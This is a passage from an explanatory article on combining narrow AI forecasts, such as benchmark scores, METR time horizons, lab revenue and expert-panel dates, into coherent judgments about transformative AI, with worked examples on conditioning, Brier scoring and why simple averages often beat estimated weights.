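# Combining many narrow AI forecasts into coherent judgments about transformative AI

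## What is being combined, and what the result should look like

Forecast combination means turning several forecasts into one. Statisticians have studied it since the 1960s, mostly for cases where many models predict the same number, such as next year's economic growth. Combining AI forecasts is harder because forecasters predict narrow things, such as a score on a mathematics test or a company's sales, while governments and investors need a judgment about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did.

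Suppose an official must write down such a judgment and has six published forecasts to work from. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, posted three of them on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, all for 31 December that year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected the next two, both dates for human-level AI, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* for RAND, a US policy research organisation. The sixth is a date from a standing panel of AI experts, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

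| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | about 80% | Planned Obsolescence |
| Longest "50% time horizon" on software tasks | 24 hours (range 15 to about 40) | Planned Obsolescence |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December's figure times twelve | $110 billion (range $60 billion to $300 billion) | Planned Obsolescence |
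| Machines that outperform humans at every task (2023 survey of AI researchers) | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Human-level AI by the criteria of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI that beats top-tenth professionals across non-physical work at tolerable cost | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Averaging doesn't help with this list. The first three entries are in different units (percent, hours and dollars). The three dates average to 2043, but they refer to different events, and Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of human-level AI.

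Each row is a component forecast, a forecast of one narrow thing. The target event is the broad event the final judgment is about, defined precisely enough that people can later tell whether it happened. Even a perfect component forecast can be far from a forecast of the target event. For instance, a high score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, does not guarantee good performance on real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's fourth and hardest tier. Two months later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the group's standard for an employee.

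### Time horizons

The time horizon needs explaining, because the name misleads. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent it then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

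Here β is the steepness of the curve and H is the 50% time horizon, the human working time at which the fitted chance of success is one half. A 24-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do anyone's day job, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score.

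A forecast of a time horizon also needs a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours at 80% success, while Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was for 50% success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, the experts' 3.4 hours corresponds to roughly 14 to 20 hours at 50% success, which removes most of the disagreement with Cotra.

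### The forms a forecast takes

A point forecast is a single number, such as 24 hours, with no indication of its uncertainty. In *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) consider point forecasts insufficient for decisions on their own. Cotra's ranges do indicate uncertainty. They run from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so Cotra gives a 20% chance to a value below the range and 20% to one above it.

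A forecaster can give a probability for an event that either happens or does not. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

The most informative form of forecast is a distribution over dates, which forecasters usually draw as a cumulative curve. The curve's height at each year is the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve can never fall, and it levels off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen. The median date is where the curve crosses 50%.

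The expert panel's date of 2050 rests on an assumption that the date alone doesn't show. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median answer was 80%. It also asked when this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100, and the median answers were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, since multiplying two medians does not give exactly the median of what individual experts would say. Comparing 2050 with dates that don't make this assumption therefore makes the panel's 50% date look about seven years too early.

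### Pooling and composing

Pooling means combining several forecasts of the same quantity or event into one. In the classic case, from 1906, Francis Galton looked at 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition and found that the middle guess was within nine pounds of the truth. Composing means building a forecast of one event from forecasts of different events or quantities. Most mistakes in combining AI forecasts come from confusing these two operations, which can give very different results from the same pair of numbers.

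Suppose two people forecast whether AI will automate software engineering by 2030, one at 60% and the other at 50%. A simple average, which is hard to improve on, gives 55%. Now suppose a single forecaster gives a 60% chance of the same event and, if it happens, a 50% chance that AI outperforms experts in every field by 2035. The chance that both happen is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Averaging the numbers in the second case would give 55% for an outcome the forecaster thinks unlikely, and multiplying them in the first would give 30% for an event both people thought at least as likely as not.

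Published AI forecasts often involve both operations. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They use three measures: time horizons, revenue, and the speed-up that engineers gain from AI. These have different units and can't be averaged directly, so each must first be converted into a date for the Automated Coder. This is composing. For example, they combine a revenue trend with a guess at how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. They then pool the three forecasts, using weights. The guesses that link a trend to the milestone can be the weakest part, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubt whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

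They then cover AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In each simulated future, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* again composes, adding the time between the two milestones to the Automated Coder's date to get the date for this AI.

### Error, bias, variance and correlation

A forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the two for a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers. These are the median forecasts for four benchmarks scored in percent:

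| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88 | 80.9 | +7.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62 | 82 | −20.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60 | 72.6 | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40 | 40.7 | −0.7 |

The average error, −6.6 points, is an estimate of the bias, the tendency to miss in one direction. The variance measures how widely the errors spread around that average. It is the mean of their squared distances from −6.6, about 110, and its square root, 10.5 points, is a typical distance. The squared bias (43) and the variance (110) add up to the mean squared error, about 152, apart from rounding. Four questions are far too few to establish a bias, and leaving out Cybench alone shrinks the average error to −2.1.

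Someone who knows a forecaster's bias can subtract it. Variance is harder to remove from one person's forecasts, but averaging across people reduces it, as long as they do not all err together. The correlation between two forecasters' errors, ρ, ranges from −1 (exact opposites) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). If both forecasters are unbiased and their errors each have a variance of 100, a typical miss of 10 points, the variance of their average is 100 × (1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0 it is 50, and the typical miss falls to 7.1 points. With ρ = 0.8 it is 90, and the typical miss is still 9.5 points, so the second forecaster adds very little. Wang and colleagues point out that forecasts would ideally fall on opposite sides of the truth but rarely do, because forecasters use similar methods and overlapping information.

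The 2025 survey gives an example of a shared error. Its organisers showed everyone the same starting figure for AI revenue, $4.7 billion, which used an August number for OpenAI although December's was higher. The median forecast was $16 billion. Cotra, who took part and placed third overall, multiplied the supplied figure to get about $17 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion. The outdated baseline explains only part of the gap, since tripling a corrected $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Most people also expected slower growth than occurred. Adding more participants who started from the same figure and expected the same growth would not have helped.

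### Scoring probabilities

A forecast of 60% is never exactly right, because the event either happens or doesn't. The Brier score measures how far off a forecast was. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Participants in the same survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in three areas. Their median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. All three events happened. The squared errors are 0.4² = 0.16, 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.35² = 0.12, with a mean of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three events are weak evidence about forecasting skill, and a fourth score of 0.16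 would have brought the mean below 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper* score, which means that forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they really believe. If someone believes a probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the right-hand side is smallest when p = q. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by hedging at 50%, and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Scoring by the plain, unsquared difference would spoil this: the same person could expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for claiming 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating. This matters for combination because a pooled forecast carries over whatever exaggeration or hedging went into it.

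A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on Saturday and a 50% chance of rain at some time during the weekend is incoherent, because rain during the weekend must be at least as likely as rain on Saturday.

### The order of work

The result should be a cumulative curve for one defined event, along with the conditions it assumes and the component forecasts behind it. Producing it takes six steps, and their order matters because mistakes in the early steps carry through to the end.

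1. Define the target event, including how people will tell that it has happened and whether the forecast assumes, say, that governments do not slow development.
2. Pool the forecasts that concern the same event. The official's three dates for human-level AI have to stay apart until someone has translated them to a common definition.
3. Test for shared error. Five forecasts that extrapolate the same trend may carry little more information than one.
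4. Compose the pooled forecasts into a forecast of the target event, stating every link and how uncertain it is. If this produces a second forecast of an event that already has one, pool again and repeat the test for shared error.
5. Check coherence, and repair any contradictions before they reach the reader.
6. Report the curve, and revise it as component forecasts resolve.

Forecasts can need revision quickly. By early March, Cotra already considered her 24-hour forecast for the end of 2026 clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By November, METR's new measurements showed leading models completing tasks that take a person about a working week, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). That is close to the top of the range Cotra had given in January.

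## Fixing the target event and the conditions attached to it

Cotra's 2020 forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in spring 2026 both gave 2050 as the median date for advanced AI, but the match is a coincidence because they were forecasting different events. Cotra's forecast was for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The panel's was for an AI product that does certain kinds of work well and cheaply enough, and was conditional on such a product arriving this century. Someone who pooled the two would get 2050 again, and might wrongly conclude that one forecast had confirmed the other.

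Forecasters use "timelines" for the dates of many different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six, ranging from the development of a system with particular abilities, through humans dropping out of AI research, to human extinction. Sarma and colleagues sort the targets into technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They add that definitions account for only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Fixing the event therefore helps separate real disagreement from confusion over words, but it will not make forecasts agree.

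### Five events with similar names

Three groups produced most of the dates an official is likely to see. One is the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose eighth survey ran in April and May 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. The AI Futures Project, which produced Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts, has largely replaced the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) with narrower milestones.

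| Event | What the AI must be able to do | Limit on cost or computing power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Code as productively on its own as the AI project's human coders would without AI | 5% of the project's computing power | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Choose and interpret experiments as well as a research staff who all match the best researcher, and also qualify as an Automated Coder | 1% of the company's computing power, apart from the coding | AI Futures Project |
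| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources | Half of US computing power for AI must be enough for any 10% of these jobs | AI Futures Project |
| AGI | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour | LEAP |
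| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Do every task better than human workers, including physical tasks | Cheaper than human workers | Grace and colleagues |

The table gives the exact definitions. The AI Futures Project also uses looser ones, such as the earlier description of TED-AI as a match for top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. LEAP's definition in the table sets the bar at the 90th percentile, but a footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary sets a higher bar, describing AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

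Forecasts that use the same label may not be about the same event. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median date of 2030 for "HLMI" from an earlier group of forecasters, compared with 2047 from the AI researchers. In that document, HLMI stands for human-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, so AI that can't do physical work such as wiring a house could still qualify.

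Anyone combining forecasts should work from the original question, because second-hand descriptions can also change the event. Sarma and colleagues describe the researchers' date for the full automation of labour, 2116, as one that requires economic deployment. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption" for this question as well as for HLMI, though they suspect that some respondents ignored the instruction.

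### Which event implies which

If event A cannot happen without event B, then A cannot come first. For any one forecaster and any year *t*,

P(A by *t*) ≤ P(B by *t*)

The only strict implication among the AI Futures milestones is that a Superhuman AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder. TED-AI nearly implies a Superhuman AI Researcher, since AI research is cognitive work, but its definition leaves out 5% of remote jobs, and AI research could be among them.

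HLMI requires the most ability of the five. It means a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people, so it could do every task in LEAP's definition as well as physical work. HLMI still doesn't imply LEAP's AGI, because LEAP requires a product on sale and the researchers gave dates for when HLMI becomes feasible. TED-AI and LEAP's AGI overlap, but neither implies the other. TED-AI has to match top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but a company could keep it private or run it at a cost that fails LEAP's test.

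Forecasters disagree most about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher leads quickly to TED-AI. Mowshowitz expects it would, because such a system could build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people who expect slower progress usually dispute this link, arguing that AI would still need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. Tadepalli finds this plausible without taking a firm side. The AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, a step beyond TED-AI, would follow within three years of an Automated Coder. A date for automated research is therefore one component of a TED-AI forecast, which also needs a separate, uncertain estimate of the time between the two.

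### Conditions that a date does not show

Dropping LEAP's assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 moves its median from 2050 to about 2057. In general, if *p* is the chance that the event happens before the cut-off, the unconditional median is the year when the conditional cumulative probability reaches 0.5/*p*. For the median expert's *p* of 80%, this threshold is 62.5%.

The unconditional median is sensitive to *p*. At 90% it would be about 2053. At 60% it would be the year in which the conditional curve reaches 83%, some time after 2065, and below 50% there would be no median date this century. The superforecasters on the panel, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, put *p* at 80% and gave a conditional median of 2047. That implies a probability of roughly 40% by 2047, so their unconditional median is also later than their conditional one.

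Multiplying medians can give a result that is off by several percentage points. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving this century. If it does arrive this century, they give it a 90%, 30% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' unconditional probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 45%, 24% and 47.5%, with a median of 45%. Anyone with the individual answers should convert each expert's forecast before taking the median.

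Grace and colleagues asked researchers to forecast HLMI on the milder condition that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If an official puts the chance of such a disruption before 2047 at 10%, and a disruption could only delay HLMI, the researchers' 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 becomes an overall chance of 45% to 50%.

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for government intervention. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed that they did not. Since then, it has made its forecasts on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues worded the condition as "no substantial deliberate slowdown" when they predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive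 in 2027. Differences between the group's older and newer dates may therefore partly reflect the changed condition rather than changed views.

Suppose the official sees a 20% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out TED-AI before 2028. Multiplying the November forecast of 35–65% by 0.8 gives 28–52%. This assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI is moving, which is doubtful, since Lifland and colleagues use their own forecast to argue for a pause. Say there is a 50% chance that AI is on course for TED-AI before 2028, and that governments or companies slow it down with a probability of 30% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 20%, but the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, rather than the 40% given by 0.5 × 0.8.

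Whether to remove the condition depends on the decision the forecast will inform. A government considering a slowdown needs to know what would happen without one, whereas a pension fund needs the date it should actually expect.

### Questions that a panel's opinion settles

In its first LEAP report, in 2025, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that December that the report had mixed up three questions:

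- How likely is rapid progress? (The main text presented the 23% as an answer to this.)
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panellists' most common description of progress? (A footnote described the question this way.)
- What percentage of panellists will choose "rapid"? (The experts actually received this question.)

The answers can differ widely. Someone certain that 30% of panellists will choose "rapid" should answer 30% to the question about percentages. But they should give 0% to "rapid" being the most common choice, because one of the other two options must get at least 35%.

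An expert's forecast of the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" can differ from the expert's own probability of rapid progress. In a simplified version of titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. The institute scored answers by squared error, which rewards stating the expected value, so this expert's best answer was 36%. Under absolute error, it would have been 20%.

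Working backwards from the published figure is no more reliable. If *s* is the forecast share, *a* the share expected to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, and *b* the share expected to choose it otherwise, the implied probability of rapid progress is

q = (s − b)/(a − b)

With *s* = 23%, shares of 90% and 20% imply that an expert gives rapid progress a 4% chance, shares of 90% and 10% imply 16%, and shares of 60% and 5% imply 33%. Nobody asked the experts for *a* and *b*. At least one superforecaster also admitted misreading the question, so the 23% probably averages answers to different questions.

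The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert predicts 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". It defended the design on the grounds that researchers can check a forecast of a panel's vote in 2030 but cannot objectively score an opinion about whether progress was rapid. It also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable, and proposed asking for the expert's own probability alongside the forecasts of the vote. That seems the better design, since an expert's view of AI and the expert's view of the panel need separate numbers. The old wording was still circulating in December 2025, when Wladawsky-Berger (2025) told blog readers that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance".

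LEAP's newer AGI question avoids the worst of this. It concerns the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, so the 80% really is a probability. But it is the probability of a panel's verdict, and panellists could recognise AGI years late or declare it early.

### Convert, bound or exclude

The official can now write down a target. Borrowing LEAP's definition saves work, although the decision at hand should come before convenience:

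*AI on general sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.*

The target does not assume that the event happens before 2100 or that nobody slows development. It also needs a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, such as a yearly vote by a named panel. The next step is to record each source's event, condition, rule and forecast date. The date matters because opinions can change quickly. The researchers' median date for HLMI became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

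| Forecast | Condition | How it would be settled | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP: AGI by 2050 | Arrives before 2100 | Majority of panellists | Convert to about 2057 |
| Grace and colleagues: HLMI by 2047 | No major disruption to science | No named judge | Use as a bound |
| Lifland and colleagues: TED-AI before 2028, 35–65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Hypothetical trial | Convert for a slowdown, then treat as a near match at most |
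| Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Hypothetical trial | Exclude from pooling, keep for composing |
| LEAP: 23% for "rapid" by 2030 | None | Share of panellists | Exclude |

HLMI includes everything the target requires, so the surveyed researchers should have expected the target no later than 2047, apart from any delay between feasibility and sale. This bound applies only to what those researchers believed in 2023, and LEAP's experts disagree with them. On a common definition, the two groups' forecasts are at least about ten years apart, although the published dates, 2047 and 2050, differ by only three years.

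The Metaculus date of about 2033 is harder to use. Sarma and colleagues note that some of the platform's criteria for AGI include robotics. Such criteria are easier to meet than the official's target in some respects and harder in others, so the date is neither an earliest nor a latest date for that target. It should stay out of the pool unless the official can estimate the time between the two events.

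### Whether "transformative AI" is too vague to forecast

A sceptic could object that this precision misses the point, because the official wanted to know about transformative AI and nobody can say exactly what that is. The vocabulary is indeed loose, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* found that people often use terms such as "foundation model" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, in addition to older ones such as "transformative AI". Defining transformative AI by historical comparison is also a problem. Historians can't name the year the Industrial Revolution happened, so a forecast of an equally large change might never be settled.

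One solution is to replace the vague event with several precise ones. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's loose prediction of "powerful AI" in testable terms. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) used unprecedented growth in world energy consumption as a sign of extremely rapid growth. Its signs of instability were unprecedented falls in energy consumption and a higher risk of COVID-scale disasters.

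Even precise definitions have limits. METR defined its terms carefully but still found signs that participants had understood some of them differently. Energy use is only a proxy, since AI could change society a great deal without pushing energy use to record levels. The AI Futures definitions are exact but describe trials that nobody can run, such as dropping a future AI into the present day, so people will have to judge from indirect evidence whether such a milestone has passed.

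LEAP's results also show why it is useful to report more than one target. Its experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they assigned a 24% probability to level 9, an impact comparable to that of agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. That adds up to 35% for something close to transformative AI, yet the same panel's converted forecast for AGI is only about 20% by 2039. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a product of medians. The experts may also expect AI to transform society before it can do nine-tenths of the work in every office job. If so, an official who waited for AGI would act too late.

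## Why a simple average is hard to beat

In theory, when the official has two forecasts of the same event, the forecaster with the better record should get more weight, and in 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how much more. But weights estimated from past results have often produced less accurate forecasts than a simple average would have.

### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose two unbiased forecasts of the same quantity have error variances s₁² and s₂², and their errors have a correlation of ρ. If the official gives weight *w* to the first forecast and 1 − *w* to the second, the error variance of the pooled forecast is

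V(w) = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρs₁s₂

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve. At its lowest point the slope is zero:

2ws₁² − 2(1 − w)s₂² + 2(1 − 2w)ρs₁s₂ = 0

Solving for *w* gives Bates and Granger's optimal weight:

w* = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

If the two variances are equal, this weight is one half, whatever the correlation. So with two forecasts, unequal weights can help only if one forecaster is more accurate than the other.

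Suppose the variances are 1 and 1.5 and the correlation is 0.5. Then ρs₁s₂ is 0.5 × √1.5, or about 0.61, and the optimal weight on the better forecast is (1.5 − 0.61)/(2.5 − 1.22), or about 0.70.

| Method | Weight on the better forecast | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecast alone | 1 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Weights that ignore the correlation | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Optimal weights | 0.70 | 0.88 |

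Equal weights give more than half of the possible improvement over the better forecast alone. Moving from equal to optimal weights cuts the variance by about 5% and the typical miss by less than 3%. If an equal-weight forecast of an arrival date typically missed by ten years, optimal weights would reduce that miss by about three months.

The formula can also give the weaker forecast a negative weight, which happens when the correlation is higher than s₁/s₂ (0.82 here). At a correlation of 0.9 the weights are 1.35 and −0.35, so the pooled forecast lies beyond the better one, on the side away from the weaker one. This makes sense if the two forecasters share most of their errors and the weaker one exaggerates them, but it is dangerous when the correlation is only a rough estimate.

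For more than two forecasts, Wang and colleagues give the general version, w* = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**), where Σ is the table of error variances and covariances and **1** is a column of ones. For six forecasts, Σ contains 21 different numbers.

### What it costs to estimate a weight

Nobody knows these variances and correlations in advance, so the official would have to estimate them from earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known. Any mistake in the weights makes the pooled forecast worse. According to *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025), estimating the weights raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about (*m* − 1)/*T*, even under favourable conditions, where *m* is the number of forecasts being combined and *T* is the number of resolved past forecasts from each forecaster.

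In the illustration, equal weights have a variance 5.6% above the optimum. With two forecasters, estimating the weights from *T* resolved forecasts each gives a variance about 1/*T* above the optimum, which falls below 5.6% once *T* passes 18. This formula is an approximation for large samples, and an exact calculation for normally distributed errors puts the threshold at 20. An official with fewer than about 20 resolved forecasts from each person should therefore expect to do better with equal weights, even though one forecaster is more accurate.

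With 20 past forecasts, the estimated weight is typically off from the true optimum of 0.70 by about 0.20 in either direction. An equal weight of 0.50 is also off by 0.20, which helps explain why the two methods break even at that point.

The break-even point depends heavily on the difference in skill. As a fraction of the optimal variance, the gain from optimal weights is

(s₂² − s₁²)² / (4s₁²s₂²(1 − ρ²))

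Keeping the correlation at 0.5 and the better forecast's variance at 1, this gives:

| Variance of the weaker forecast | Best weight on the better forecast | Extra variance from equal weights | Past forecasts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.3% | about 330 |
| 1.2 | 0.59 | 1.1% | about 90 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 5.6% | about 20 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 16.7% | about 8 |

More forecasters make the problem worse. With ten forecasters and 20 resolved questions, (m − 1)/T is 45%, and few sets of weights could improve on a simple average by that much.

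### The record in economic forecasting

Most of the evidence comes from economics, where outcomes arrive every quarter. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) catalogued more than 200 publications and found near-unanimous agreement that combining forecasts improves accuracy. Simple methods often did well compared with complicated ones. In the M-competition of 1982, one of the larger tests, researchers applied many forecasting methods to 1,001 economic series. The simple average of the methods did better than the one other combination the organisers tried. Clemen intended his paper as a guide to the literature rather than a critical review, so it shows that the finding was widespread but doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

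Stock and Watson (2004) named this finding the forecast combination puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They used quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country, and made a separate forecast from each predictor. A predictor that worked in one country or period often failed in another, and on average the individual forecasts did worse than a benchmark that used only past growth. Combined forecasts often beat the benchmark. The best combinations, such as the mean, responded least to the recent performance of each forecast.

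People's forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried to beat the simple average of forecasts from the European Central Bank's regular survey of professional forecasters. They tested weights based on past performance, estimated optimal weights, trimmed means and several other methods. Few beat the average for economic growth or unemployment. More did for inflation, but anyone who tries many methods will find some that win by luck. After allowing for this, they warned against assuming that the improvements would last.

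A simple average does not always beat a weighted one. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1983), Winkler and Makridakis tested five ways of estimating weights, and two beat the unweighted average. But simple averages remain competitive. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series in the more recent M4 competition.

### Why estimated weights disappoint

The most common explanation, as in the break-even calculation, is error in estimating weights from limited data. Smith and Wallis (2009) give this explanation in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. The effect is clearest when equal weights happen to be optimal, because estimating weights then only adds noise to the pooled forecast.

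Smith and Wallis also support the older advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights. In the illustration, this means giving the better forecast a weight of s₂²/(s₁² + s₂²), or 0.60. If the official knew the variances exactly, this weight would still achieve three-quarters of the possible gain. It is also much easier to estimate and can't be negative.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, point out that the usual derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, when in practice they are random because they come from random data. They show that pooling two unbiased forecasts, *y*₁ and *y*₂, can then give a biased result:

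bias = cov(w, y₁ − y₂)

The bias appears if the first forecaster tends to get a high weight when their forecast is higher than the second's. This could happen with AI. After a year of fast progress, the people who predicted it would gain weight, and their next forecasts might also be the most aggressive. If the weights are independent of the forecasts, there is no bias, but their randomness still adds var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂) to the variance.

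Claeskens and colleagues then simulated one million short histories, each with 30 observations for estimating the weight. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, estimated optimal weights gave a variance 3–4% higher than equal weights did. When one forecast had more than twice the error variance of the other, estimated weights gave a variance about 15% lower. The bias was negligible in every case, so any harm from estimating the weights came almost entirely from the added variance. Bias is possible, but it does not seem to be the main reason that averages win.

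Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gains are small enough that the error outweighs them. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, checked this using forecasts of economic growth from 1980 onwards in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasters had similar error variances, and their errors were nearly always positively correlated, with only one negative correlation among 1,229 pairs. Large gains require either big differences in skill or errors that offset each other, and Elliott found little of either.

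Elliott also formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters, estimated weights on the first two-thirds of each group's shared record, and tested them on the rest. The simple average beat the weighted average in more than half of the groups. Some of the records were very short. A group needed only 15 shared forecasts to be included, which left ten for estimating the weights. Elliott and Liao later required more than 40 shared forecasts, and the two methods were about even across the resulting 6,648 groups. The groups are not independent, because the same people appear in many of them and everyone was forecasting the same economy.

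To test whether the result depended on the survey, Elliott and Liao generated random patterns of correlation among equally accurate forecasters, excluding patterns with negative correlations or negative optimal weights. Equal weights were less than 5% worse than optimal weights in the vast majority of cases. With seven forecasters and 100 past observations, estimating the weights added more error than optimal weights could remove in nearly all cases. With 200 observations, this was still true in 90% of cases. But when they allowed negative optimal weights, estimated weights often beat the average. The case for averaging therefore depends on the assumption that optimal weights are not negative, which fits the US survey well but may not fit a more varied group of forecasters.

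Past performance may also be a poor guide to future performance. Stock and Watson found their result hard to explain if the economy behaves the same way over time. When its behaviour changes, the weights that were best on average over twenty years may be wrong now. Using only recent results helps but leaves fewer observations, which increases the estimation error. This is a serious problem for AI, where the rate of progress has changed within a few surveys.

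### Matching the best forecaster or beating everyone

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) argue in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that people combine forecasts for two different purposes and often use a method suited to the wrong one. Sometimes one forecaster already knows nearly everything useful, and the aim should be to do as well as that person without knowing in advance who it is. In other cases each forecaster knows something the others don't, and a good combination can beat all of them.

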